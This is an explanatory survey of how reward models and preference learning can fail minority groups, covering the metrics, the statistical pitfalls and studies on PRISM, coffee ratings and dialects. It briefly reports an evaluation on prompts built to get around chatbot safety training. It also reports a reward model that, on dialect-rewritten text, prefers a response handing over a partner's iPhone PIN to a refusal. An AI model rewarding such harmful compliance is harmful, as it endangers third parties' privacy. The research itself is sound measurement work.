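The same approach failed on language. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. A model trained on their pooled choices produced far more medium-length sentences than either wanted, and the researchers report that this time they could not separate the two annotators' preferences.

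Anonymous comparisons may provide too few win rates to reveal a group that is being failed. If two groups each follow the Bradley–Terry rule on four responses, there are seven unknowns (three utility gaps per group and one group size) but only six win rates. At least five responses to the same prompt are therefore necessary, and many preference datasets have two. With so few, separating the groups requires assuming that tastes carry over from one prompt to another. Sometimes even the right assumptions are not enough. A developer who knew that the coin-flip population had two groups, and knew their exact sizes and β, still could not tell which response the minority needed.

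### Predicting a spread of scores

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, a method that tries to detect disagreement in ordinary anonymous data. The model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. The range is meant to represent how much different people, or the same people applying different criteria, would value the response.

In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response. To predict a choice, imagine drawing one score at random from each response's range. The predicted probability that people choose y over y′ is the probability that y's draw is higher:

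Φ( [m(y) − m(y′)] / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the curve of the probit link. Training uses the same loss as ordinary reward modelling, with this probability in place of the logistic one. Another version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, so the range can have any shape.

A response that half of people love and half hate wins about half the time, whether it is compared with good or bad responses. A wide range of scores can explain this pattern but a single score can't, so the model infers a wide range from the response's results against several others.

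To summarize a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

If r² is close to 1, the differences between responses account for nearly all the variation in scores. A low value suggests that much of the variation comes from something the model has no data on, such as who was judging.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. At first the model could predict the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, then trained separate models on each criterion and on the mixture.

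| r² by training data | Mean and standard deviation | Ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions r² is lowest for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without prior information about it. But 0.53 is the value for mixed criteria in one column and for a single criterion in the other, so a developer with one dataset and one value of r² couldn't tell whether it was low. The test also used an unusually strong conflict, with two opposed criteria in equal shares, which is much easier to detect than a 5% group.

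The paper left open when the predicted ranges are accurate, and later work gives reasons to doubt them. Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that no M-estimator can reliably recover the variance of people's utility gaps from anonymous data. Their proof also covers this method, which trains by minimizing an average loss. The ranges must therefore depend partly on the assumed shape and on treating the two draws as independent, even though one person judges both responses. Chhan and colleagues also object that such models may need restrictive assumptions and a lot of data.

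The limit is clearest in the coin-flip population, where all win rates are 50%. The model gives every response the same mean, and the formula then predicts 50% whatever the standard deviations are, so the data give no reason to prefer a wide range to a narrow one. For the same reason, r² would be zero both for this population and for one in which nobody cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the ranges to make a reward model more cautious. They scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of the mean. They counted how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. For the ten-score version, the rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

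This caution would not help low-income students. The bottom of the grant answer's range is −1, its value to well-off students, while the answer without the grant scores 0. The model would therefore leave the grant out even if it predicted both ranges perfectly. Scoring by the bottom of the range penalizes every response people disagree about, including those a minority badly needs.

### A group that every response fails

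When Chhan and colleagues trained their simulated robot for longer, it learned to move forward and jump high at the same time. Users who wanted different things now preferred the same behaviour, so the clustering method stopped finding two groups, but in this case neither group was still being failed.

The groups would also merge if the robot could do neither. Suppose a college-admissions assistant has never learned about the grant, so no response mentions it. Low-income students then choose between responses for clarity or tone, much as everyone else does, so they agree with the majority and take as long to decide. Even if the developer had every student's name, income and response times, they would find no sign of a problem in the comparisons. To find this failure, the developer would have to ask the students whether they got what they needed, or check whether they applied for the grant.

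## How should the failure of a subgroup be measured?

Suppose the developer of the admissions assistant does ask the students, and each one reports what share of their needs it met, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The developer still has to summarize thousands of these scores in a way that reveals a failure. Several methods do this, but they can identify different students as the ones the assistant failed, even on the same data.

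Here are invented scores for four separate groups of students. The last column is the best average each group could get if the developer trained the assistant for that group alone.

| | Share of students | Mean score | Best achievable mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year applicants | 60% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Transfer applicants | 30% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Applicants who write in Somali | 8% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
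| Military veterans | 2% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The Somali writers score low because the underlying language model knows little Somali, which preference training can't fix. The veterans score low because the assistant rarely mentions their education benefits, although it has the information. The table doesn't separate out the one in twenty first-year applicants who grew up in foster care. The assistant's answers assume that parents will help with the forms, so these students, 3% of the total, score 0.15, while the other first-year applicants score 0.95. Within each of the other three groups, everyone scores the same.

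| Measure | Result | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all students | 0.84 | Nobody |
| Worst-group score | 0.50 | Somali writers |
| Best-to-worst gap | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | Somali writers |
| Worst-minus-mean gap | 0.50 − 0.84 = −0.34 | Somali writers |
| Mean of the worst-off 5% of students | 0.29 | Mostly students from foster care |
| Highest group distortion | 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.50 | Veterans |

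Group means are the obvious place to start, but each can hide people just as the overall mean does. The mean of 0.91 for first-year applicants doesn't show how the students from foster care among them fared.

The worst-group score depends only on the lowest group. The veterans could fall from 0.60 to 0.51 without changing it.

The best-to-worst gap can shrink when service gets worse. If an update lowered the scores for both first-year and transfer applicants to 0.60, the gap would fall from 0.41 to 0.10 even though no student would be better off.

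The worst-minus-mean gap has the same fault, and it also understates the failure of large groups, because a large group with low scores pulls the overall mean down. If the worst-scoring group has share w, the gap equals −(1 − w) times the difference between everyone else's mean and that group's mean. If Somali writers were 60% of students and each group's mean score stayed the same, the gap would shrink from −0.34 to −0.15, although many more students would be badly served.

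### The worst-off 5%

To find the mean of the worst-off 5%, the developer sorts all students by score and averages the lowest 5%. These are all the students from foster care (3% of all students) and some of the Somali writers (another 2% of all students), so the result is (3 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.50)/5 = 0.29.

Li, Namkoong and Xia use this measure in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) because it limits how badly any group of a given size can do. Every group that makes up at least 5% of students must average at least 0.29, whether or not anyone has thought of it as a group. The developer can also start from a minimum acceptable average score and work out how large a group must be for the guarantee to hold. If the minimum is 0.40, the group must make up at least 10.5% of students, so the guarantee doesn't cover a group as small as the veterans.

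The measure requires no group labels, but it requires a reliable score for each person. Suppose every student has the same 84% chance of being satisfied, and each answers yes or no once. About 16% of the answers will be "no", so the lowest 5% will all be "no" and the measure will be 0, even though all students are served equally well.

Li and colleagues address this by predicting each person's expected score from recorded attributes, such as age or the length of the prompt. They fit the prediction on one part of the data, average the scores of the worst-off share on another, and correct for errors in the prediction. The result depends on which attributes the developer has recorded. If none of them predicts who grew up in foster care, every first-year applicant gets a predicted score of 0.91, and the worst-off 5% would consist entirely of Somali writers, with a mean of 0.50.

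### Distortion for each group

Brodkey and colleagues adapt the measure from *Distortion of AI Alignment* to groups. A group's distortion is the average utility it would get from the best single policy for that group, divided by what it actually gets. Both policies must stay within the same distance of the reference policy. (A policy that gives different members different answers can do better than any single policy, so distortion can fall below 1.)

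In the table, distortion is 1.10 for the Somali writers and 1.50 for the veterans. This helps in deciding what to fix, because better preference training could do a lot for the veterans and very little for the Somali writers. But it also makes the Somali writers' failure look minor. If the assistant knew nothing about veterans' benefits, the best achievable score for veterans would fall to about 0.60 and their distortion to about 1, even though the assistant would serve them no better.

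Brodkey and colleagues tried the measure on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. They turned the ratings into one simulated choice per person for training, and held out other people's ratings to measure how well the result served each group. Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture of coffees, had a worse average worst-group distortion (1.28) than serving the four coffees at random (1.12). It raised average utility over the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, so the 1.28 figure is weak evidence about groups in general. The result does show that a method can do better than random choice on average but worse for the worst-served group.

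### The masking ratio

*Position*, a 2026 paper on what pooled preference data hide, compares a model's error within groups with its error on the pool. The researchers simulated two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes of a response and fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. When the conflict was strong, the model gave little weight to any of the attributes. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled choices and 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If these are errors in predicted choice probabilities, the model was typically off by about 9 percentage points on the pool and 25 within a group.

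The masking ratio is the within-group error divided by the aggregate error. In a second demonstration, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups were gradually made more different. The figures from the first demonstration give a ratio between 7.5 and 8.75, which fits the paper's description of an eightfold gap. That is about twice the highest value in the second demonstration, so the two must differ in their settings or in how they calculate error, and neither result should be taken as typical.

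The ratio is also unreliable when the aggregate error is small. If the errors for two groups cancel exactly, as in the example from Wu and Bodhwani, the aggregate error is zero and the ratio is infinite. Halving the aggregate error doubles the ratio even if neither group's error changes. Reporting the subgroup and aggregate errors separately is more informative than reporting their ratio.

*Position* makes too strong a general claim when it argues that no amount of pooled data can identify the groups' sizes and preferences. The claim is true of two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences, because every pair then splits 50–50 however strongly people feel. But a developer who knows that two unequal groups have opposite preferences and follow the Bradley–Terry rule can infer their sizes. If the groups are 70% and 30% of people, the pooled win rate levels off near 70%, the larger group's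 share, as the difference between two responses grows.

The paper proposes that work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to respect people's differing values, should disclose four things:

- which subgroups the data contain, and in what proportions
- what the data imply about preferences within each subgroup, including the uncertainty
- how large the identification gap is, meaning how much the pooled data leave undetermined about the subgroups
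- how much the conclusions change if the assumed mixture of subgroups changes

The last item is the most practical when nobody has labelled the annotators by group, because a researcher can rerun the analysis with other assumptions. Calculating a masking ratio requires knowing what each group prefers. That was easy in a simulation, but with real people it requires choices labelled by group, and a developer who has those can measure each group's error directly.

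### Auditing a reward model with its own scores

A developer with no ratings from users might score each group's answers with the reward model. But the reward model learned from the pooled choices and misses what they miss. In the grant example, it would score the loss of the grant information as an improvement, even for low-income students. A second reward model trained on the same choices would make the same error, so its scores would wrongly appear to confirm the first model's.

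*Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats this as a measurement error. Pooling choices into one reward shows which response is most widely acceptable, but researchers then read a high reward as evidence that the model serves people with different views. An audit needs evidence from the group itself. In the grant example, a small held-out set of low-income students' choices would be enough to reveal the failure, because the reward model would get all of them wrong.

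### Comparing one group's scores with another's

Fitting a separate reward model to each group's choices avoids the pooling, but the developer still can't compare the scores between groups. Suppose an update raises the learned reward by 2 for veterans and by 0.5 for transfer applicants. The veterans may care four times as much about the change, or they may just choose more consistently, and the developer can't tell which from the choices alone.

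*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the scale vary with recorded facts about the annotator and estimates it together with the reward. This can stop careless annotators from distorting the fit, but it can't show who cares more.

Theory doesn't supply a common unit either. Aouad and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. This is a good reason to add utilities, but it leaves open how to put them on the same scale. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, they describe that person's choices equally well but count ten times as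 much in the sum.

Asking people for ratings helps, but people use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, notes that some annotators bunch their scores together on a scale from 0 to 100, some spread them out, and some start from a different baseline. It estimates a correction for each rater and pulls it towards the average.

Removing each rater's baseline can hide a real failure. If veterans rate every answer 20 points lower because every answer leaves out their benefits, this correction would make them look as satisfied as everyone else.

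Distortion avoids part of the problem by comparing each group only with itself. If veterans gave half the score for the same experience, their distortion would be 0.45/0.30, which is still 1.50. But distortion depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to the veterans' original utilities of 0.90 and 0.60 would reduce it to 1.90/1.60, or about 1.19. Pairwise choices don't determine where zero is, so measuring distortion requires ratings in which 0 has a definite meaning. The safest measure is an outcome that means the same for everyone, such as whether a student applied for all the aid they qualified for.

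### Groups that nobody listed

Suppose that 20% of users are older, 10% write in a minority language, and 2% belong to both groups. The assistant scores 0.30 with people in both groups and 0.90 with everyone else. A breakdown by age gives 0.84 for older users, and a breakdown by language gives 0.78 for minority-language users. Both scores are far above 0.30, and neither would cause much alarm.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race, but separate breakdowns by age and by race did not reveal this variation.

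Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, show that the data needed to find the largest gap grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Their test uses the average over the worst-off share of groups instead of the single worst one. The data needed then grow at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups. But the test tolerates unequal performance in a small share of groups, which may include the group a developer most needs to find.

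*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance for all the groups together, so that data about one group also inform the estimates for others. On two public datasets and some partly simulated ones, this method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

A simple regression that adds one effect for age and one for language can miss a failure that occurs only among users who belong to both groups. For those users in the example, it would predict a score of 0.73, when the true score is 0.30. The paper recommends checking how well the regression fits, which could expose the mistake if the data include enough of these users.

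None of this helps if the relevant fact isn't in the records. Roy and colleagues built synthetic medical data with known causes of disparity and tested an audit on it. Their diagnostic identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases. When they ran it on the wrong columns in another 48 cases, it identified none of the causes and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### How much can 200 comparisons show?

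Of 10,000 randomly sampled comparisons, a 2% group supplies about 200. If p is the share of a group's n comparisons that a reward model gets right, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where it gives:

| Group's share of 10,000 comparisons | Comparisons from the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | ±2.2 points |
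| 2% | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 0.2% | 20 | ±21.9 points |

With 200 comparisons from a 2% group, the developer knows the accuracy for that group only to within about 7 percentage points. If the developer tests two versions of a model on separate sets of 200 comparisons from the group, the difference between them has a margin of almost 10 points. To get the group's margin down to 2 points by random sampling, the developer would need 2,400 comparisons from the group and about 120,000 in all.

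The true margin is often wider, because the formula treats the comparisons as independent. Suppose the 200 comparisons come from ten annotators with 20 each, and results from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, so the 200 comparisons carry as much information as 69 independent ones. The margin grows to about 12 points.

With margins this wide, an audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. They suggest comparing each gap with the smallest gap the data could have revealed. In their synthetic data, this comparison predicted statistical significance better than the raw gap did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.56.

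### Why the lowest score looks worse than it is

If a reward model's true accuracy is 70% for each of 20 groups, and a developer tests it on 200 comparisons per group, the lowest score will be about 64% on average and the highest about 76%, purely by chance. The developer would see a 12-point gap between groups that the model serves equally well. With 50 comparisons per group, the expected gap doubles to 24 points.

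This happens because choosing the group with the lowest score also selects for random error that pushes scores down. When groups differ in size, the smallest are the most likely to have the highest or lowest scores.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarize differences between groups, including the best-to-worst gap and the largest distance from the mean. All six overstated the true differences. For the variance between groups, they give the exact amount:

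expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group scores.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the bias, but calculating a confidence interval with the bootstrap, the usual method, brings it back. The bootstrap randomly resamples the data many times and recalculates the result each time. The bias returns because resampling adds more noise to data that already contain sampling noise.

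In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance in accuracy between groups was zero. Over 1,000 runs, the ordinary 95% intervals for that variance never included zero. When the researchers subtracted both contributions of noise, 99.7% of the intervals included it.

They then applied this method to a model that predicts income from US census data. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and age in how often the model recognized high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero. That doesn't establish that the model treats the groups equally. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, so even a large difference could have gone undetected.

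The same study can show both a real failure and a gap that arises by chance from picking the lowest group score. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies image classifiers that return a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. In one test, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of the worst group, waterbirds photographed on land. That failure was real, and using a separate threshold for each group fixed most of it. The lowest of the four groups still fell 1.8 to 4.5 points below the groups' average, which is about what chance would produce if the method worked perfectly for every group.

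### Do optimized prompts help the worst group?

Such errors also affect claims of progress. Prompt optimization software rewrites the instructions given to a language model, tests many versions on labelled examples and keeps the best. When the aim is to serve all groups well, researchers often report the worst-group gain, which is the lowest group score with the new prompt minus the lowest with the old one.

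In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested what that number measures. They used three tasks: detecting toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, detecting contradictions between sentences from ten genres, and detecting toxic comments in six languages. For each task, they compared the original prompt with optimized ones and with 11 simple edits that only made the model more or less strict. They ran the tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B and scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible answers.

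The researchers redrew the test examples 4,000 times to find out how large a gain chance alone would produce. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage over the original, and recorded the largest gain that remained.

| | Identities | Genres | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain, in points | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
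| Average best gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Probability of a best gain at least this large by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |
| How often the worst group stayed the worst in redrawn data | 47% | 91% | 93% |

Only the gain on genres was clearly more than luck. On identities, the best of 36 prompts did worse than the best of 36 useless prompts would do on average. Every identity had the same number of test examples, so small groups weren't the cause. Several identities had similar scores, and the lowest-scoring one changed from one redrawn sample to the next.

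The worst-group gain can also hide a real improvement. One optimized prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. German slipped from 77.7% to 74.5%, a drop within the range of chance, and became the new worst language. The worst-group gain was therefore only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

The number of groups also affects whether a gain can be detected. On the whole genre test set, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts had significant gains. Marchenko and Somov then divided the same examples into ten random groups and looked at the lowest-scoring one. The typical effect stayed the same size, but the margins of error roughly tripled and none of the gains was significant.

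Finally, they ran the four optimized prompts that had significantly helped the group that started out worst on two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and two of the prompts made the group significantly worse off on at least one model.

These tasks have correct answers and groups of equal size, so the exact figures won't carry over to preference data. A preference evaluation with a 2% group would usually be noisier. The paper ends with seven checks, six of which need no new data. The seven include reporting how many prompts the researchers tried, the result expected by chance, and both the gain for the group that started worst and the change in the lowest group score.

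### Getting a reliable answer about a small group

The most direct remedy is to collect more data from the group. If a developer takes 2,000 of the 10,000 comparisons from the 2% group instead of 200, the group's margin of error falls from 6.9 points to 2.2. The developer can still estimate the overall average by weighting the group at 2%, and the margin for that average rises only from 0.98 to 1.07 points. However, finding enough members of the group may be expensive, and the developer can oversample only groups it can identify.

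Every group score should come with a confidence interval that accounts for the number of groups. With 20 groups and ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 64%. To reduce that chance to 5%, each interval has to be about 50% wider, which gives a group with 200 comparisons a margin of error of almost 11 percentage points.

Shrinkage pulls each group's score towards the average, and pulls hardest where there is little data. Marchenko and Somov use the formula

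adjusted score = (n × group score + κ × average score)/(n + κ),

where κ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the average is 80% and κ is 100. A group that scores 50% on 2,000 comparisons gets an adjusted score of 51%, and a group that scores 50% on 20 comparisons gets 75%.

Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, because many extreme scores from small groups are flukes. But if the second group really is at 50%, shrinkage hides most of its failure. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) shows the same risk in simulated clinical trials. In one scenario, a shrinkage method's typical error averaged 0.13 across patient subgroups but ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. A developer who uses shrinkage should also publish the unadjusted scores, with the number of comparisons behind each.

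A developer can avoid mistaking bad luck for a real failure by using one set of data to find the worst group and another to measure it. In the example with 20 equally well-served groups, if the developer searched using half of each group's 200 comparisons, the lowest group would score about 61%. In the other half, the same group would average 70% because its bad luck wouldn't carry over, while a group that was really at 61% would still average 61%.

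Splitting the data leaves only 100 comparisons for the second measurement, with a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. A better method is to search all the existing data and then collect new comparisons only from the group that looks worst. About 2,400 would reduce the margin to 2 points, whereas random sampling would take 50 times as many for a group that supplies 2% of comparisons. The developer can then track that specific group across versions, repeating the search each time in case another group has fallen below it.

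## What have studies of reward models and mixed populations found?

Much of the evidence about which people reward models fail comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the responses. Participants also reported their age, religion, education and other personal details, which few preference datasets record. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to see how real people's choices differ by group, although some groups have only a handful of members.

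### Do reward models agree with some groups more than others?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM to audit nine public reward models. They calculated how often each model agreed with the people in each group about which of two responses was better. For each of nine attributes, they then took the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The gaps below are averages over the nine models.

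| Attribute | People in the smallest group | Average gap, in points | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 11.6 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 7.7 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 43 | 5.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 5.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Education | 3 | 4.4 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 95 | 3.7 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 43 | 3.7 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 21 | 3.6 | 7 of 9 |
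| Gender | 20 | 2.5 | 4 of 9 |

Religion has the largest gap, which reached 16.1 points for one model. But PRISM includes only three Sikhs, five Hindus, six followers of folk religions and ten Buddhists. By a rough calculation, ten groups of these sizes would show a gap of about 7 points even if a model agreed equally well with all of them. That assumes every pair of responses is independent, but each person contributed about 45 pairs. If results from the same person had a correlation of just 0.03, the gap expected by chance would be about 11 points. Most of the religion gap could therefore be noise. All nine models show a large gap, but this is weak evidence that the gap is real because the researchers tested them on the same few people.

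The location gap is more convincing. The smallest region has 43 people, and the same calculation puts the gap from chance alone at 2 to 4 points, compared with the 5.9 the researchers found. Their significance tests also support this. One model's 5.1-point gap between regions was highly significant, while another's 10.1-point gap between religions was not significant.

The findings on location and ethnicity may largely be the same finding. PRISM has 117 Black participants and 114 participants in Africa, and many of them are probably the same people. This overlap might also explain why ethnicity matters more than age here, while Petrova, Gordon and Blindow found that age mattered more for chatbot rankings within the US and UK.

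Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because the people who label preference data are concentrated in a few regions. This is plausible, but they had no demographic information about the people who labelled the training data for these nine models. They also report that larger models tend to be fairer. The gaps they measured give this little support, because the largest model had the 16.1-point gap for religion and the second-largest had the biggest average gap across all nine attributes.

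The researchers then fine-tuned two reward models to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' points of view. The average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. The researchers report that agreement improved for groups the models had served poorly. But the models' scores on four general tests also fell, by about 5 points on average for the first and 9 for the second. One risk of this kind of training is that a reward model can close the gaps by scoring every response the same, which would make it useless.

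### Education groups in PRISM and Community Alignment

Imai and colleagues found that education groups with few comparisons tended to have below-average preference margins, both on PRISM and on the English part of Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. The preference margin is the log-probability the trained policy gives to the response a person chose, minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one.

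But the smallest groups must have been almost absent from the test sets. In PRISM, people who never finished primary school account for about 0.2% of the exchanges, those who stopped after primary school for 0.9%, and those who left secondary school early for 1.5%. A random sample of 425 comparisons would include about one, four and six from these groups, respectively.

The audit by Li and colleagues used far more of PRISM and found a significant difference by education for only two of its nine reward models. This doesn't directly contradict Imai and colleagues, because agreement and margins are different measures. But together the two studies give little reason to think that preference learning is reliably worse for people with less education.

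A low margin also does not always mean that the policy has failed to learn a group's preferences. Language models usually give longer responses a lower probability because they have more words. Unless the calculation corrects for length, a group that likes long answers will have low margins even if the policy has learned to favour those answers.

Imai and colleagues then tested MixDPO, their version of DPO that lets β follow a distribution. On PRISM, it raised the average margin in groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. They also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained policy's responses with the same model's responses before preference training. For the larger of their two language models, the win rate was 51% with ordinary DPO and 60% or 62% with MixDPO, depending on the distribution used for β. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one distribution raised the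 win rate from 69% to 72%, and the other lowered it to 58%.

The higher margins are encouraging, but they could come from a policy that has become more confident about choices it already got right. The researchers also acknowledge that MixDPO assumes people share one idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it. The method therefore can't represent two groups that want opposite things, the case that matters most for a minority with its own needs.

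### Four coffees

The coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues avoids some of these problems because every participant rated every option. The data come from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities, with 0 for the lowest rating and 1 for the highest.

| How the coffee is chosen | Average worst-group distortion |
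|---|---|
| Nash learning, with the same mixture for everyone | 1.28 |
| An equal chance of each coffee, without training | 1.12 |
| A policy that knows which groups each person belongs to | 1.08 |

For the whole population, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.005, meaning it delivered about 99.5% of the average utility possible with the best single mixture of coffees. The worst-served group got only about 78% of the utility its own best mixture would have given it. Among the studies of real people here, this is the clearest example of a nearly perfect average hiding a group that does much worse.

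The study also provides some evidence about which groups lose out. Before training, the researchers used a separate sample to compare each group's preferences between pairs of coffees with the whole sample's.

| Group | People | Preferences compared with everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 or over | 483 | Negatively correlated |
| Women | 759 | Negatively correlated |
| Low self-rated coffee expertise | 815 | Negatively correlated |
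| Parents | 767 | Positively correlated |
| People who work from home | 1,424 | Positively correlated |

When the researchers let Nash learning move further from an equal chance of each coffee, it served the population better but the three groups with negative correlations worse. It also fell furthest behind the policy that knew people's groups when serving these three. There were almost equal numbers of women and parents, so group size can't explain why Nash learning fell further behind for women than for parents. A better explanation is that it moved towards coffees that most people liked but these groups didn't.

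The researchers deliberately included groups that disagreed with the majority, which makes large distortions more likely. Each test used only a tenth of the data, or about 48 people aged 45 or over. Picking the worst group from such small samples inflates all three distortion figures. The comparison between methods is more reliable because the researchers tested the methods on the same people.

Treating the lowest rating as worth nothing also increases the distortions, since someone who rates a coffee 1 out of 5 may still benefit from drinking it. A person who gets a coffee they don't much like also loses far less than a student who never hears about a grant.

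### Dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge responses as accurately in African-American English as in Standard American English. They took 1,843 comparisons from a benchmark that labels the better response in each, and used rule-based software to rewrite the prompts and responses in African-American English. They then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

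Accuracy fell for every model, by between 1 and 7 points and by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one comparison, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the text was in Standard American English, but preferred the response that gave a PIN when the text was rewritten.

The rewriting itself may account for some of the drop. The developers of some of the rules asked speakers of African-American English to check the output on social media posts, and they rated it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might therefore give lower scores because the text is awkward rather than because it is in the dialect. Mire and colleagues also assumed that the better response stays better after rewriting, and didn't ask speakers of the dialect which responses they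 preferred.

A partial check on this used 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, by speakers of African-American English, which people had rewritten in Standard American English. All 17 models scored the standard version higher on the software's rewrites, but only six did on these human-written texts. Nine scored the African-American English version higher, and two scored neither clearly higher. Tweets without a prompt are unusual material for a reward model, so this doesn't settle the question, but it casts doubt on the idea that the models generally score the dialect lower.

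All 17 models gave higher scores to responses in Standard American English even when the prompt was in African-American English. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it not to answer people in their own dialect, but users might not object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used Standard American English.

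In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found a less consistent pattern. Yang gave ten reward models about 1,200 reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same correct answer following both versions of each problem. Eight of the models gave significantly different average scores to the two versions, but the differences were small, and which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Averaged over the models, scores were higher for Standard American English on algorithm problems and higher for African-American English on logic and planning.

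The two versions in this test have different prompts, so the differences Yang found may partly reflect arbitrary offsets between a reward model's scores for different prompts. The accuracy test in *Rejected Dialects* doesn't have this problem, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

Yang's tests of language models give stronger evidence that speakers of African-American English get worse service. Models trained to follow instructions were about 3 points less accurate when the same problems were written in the dialect. Random typing errors, odd capitalization and translation into other languages lowered their accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Models without that training also predicted text in the dialect less well. At least part of the gap therefore exists before preference training begins, and better preference data alone may not remove it.

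### Groups played by language models

Researchers can use simulations to study groups that are hard to recruit, but the results depend on how they build the simulated people. Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group, in 50 words or fewer. They then scored the answers with a reward model.

Answers from a non-religious point of view had the highest average score in the religion category, at −6.33. Christian answers averaged −6.94, Muslim answers −7.08 and Buddhist answers −7.23. All the groups answered the same questions, so any offset the reward model adds to every answer to a question cancels out in the comparison. If the model follows the Bradley–Terry rule, the 0.9 difference between the non-religious and Buddhist averages corresponds to people choosing the non-religious answer about 71% of the time.

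A language model wrote the Buddhist answers, so their low scores may reflect its stereotype of what a Buddhist would say, or answers that spend their 50 words on religion instead of the question.

The researchers also scored real statements about civic values from institutions in seven countries and interpreted the results as evidence of geographic bias. But the Canadian statements had the second-lowest average score, while the generated answers from a North American perspective scored among the highest. The statements also came from different organizations, so their scores may reflect content more than geography.

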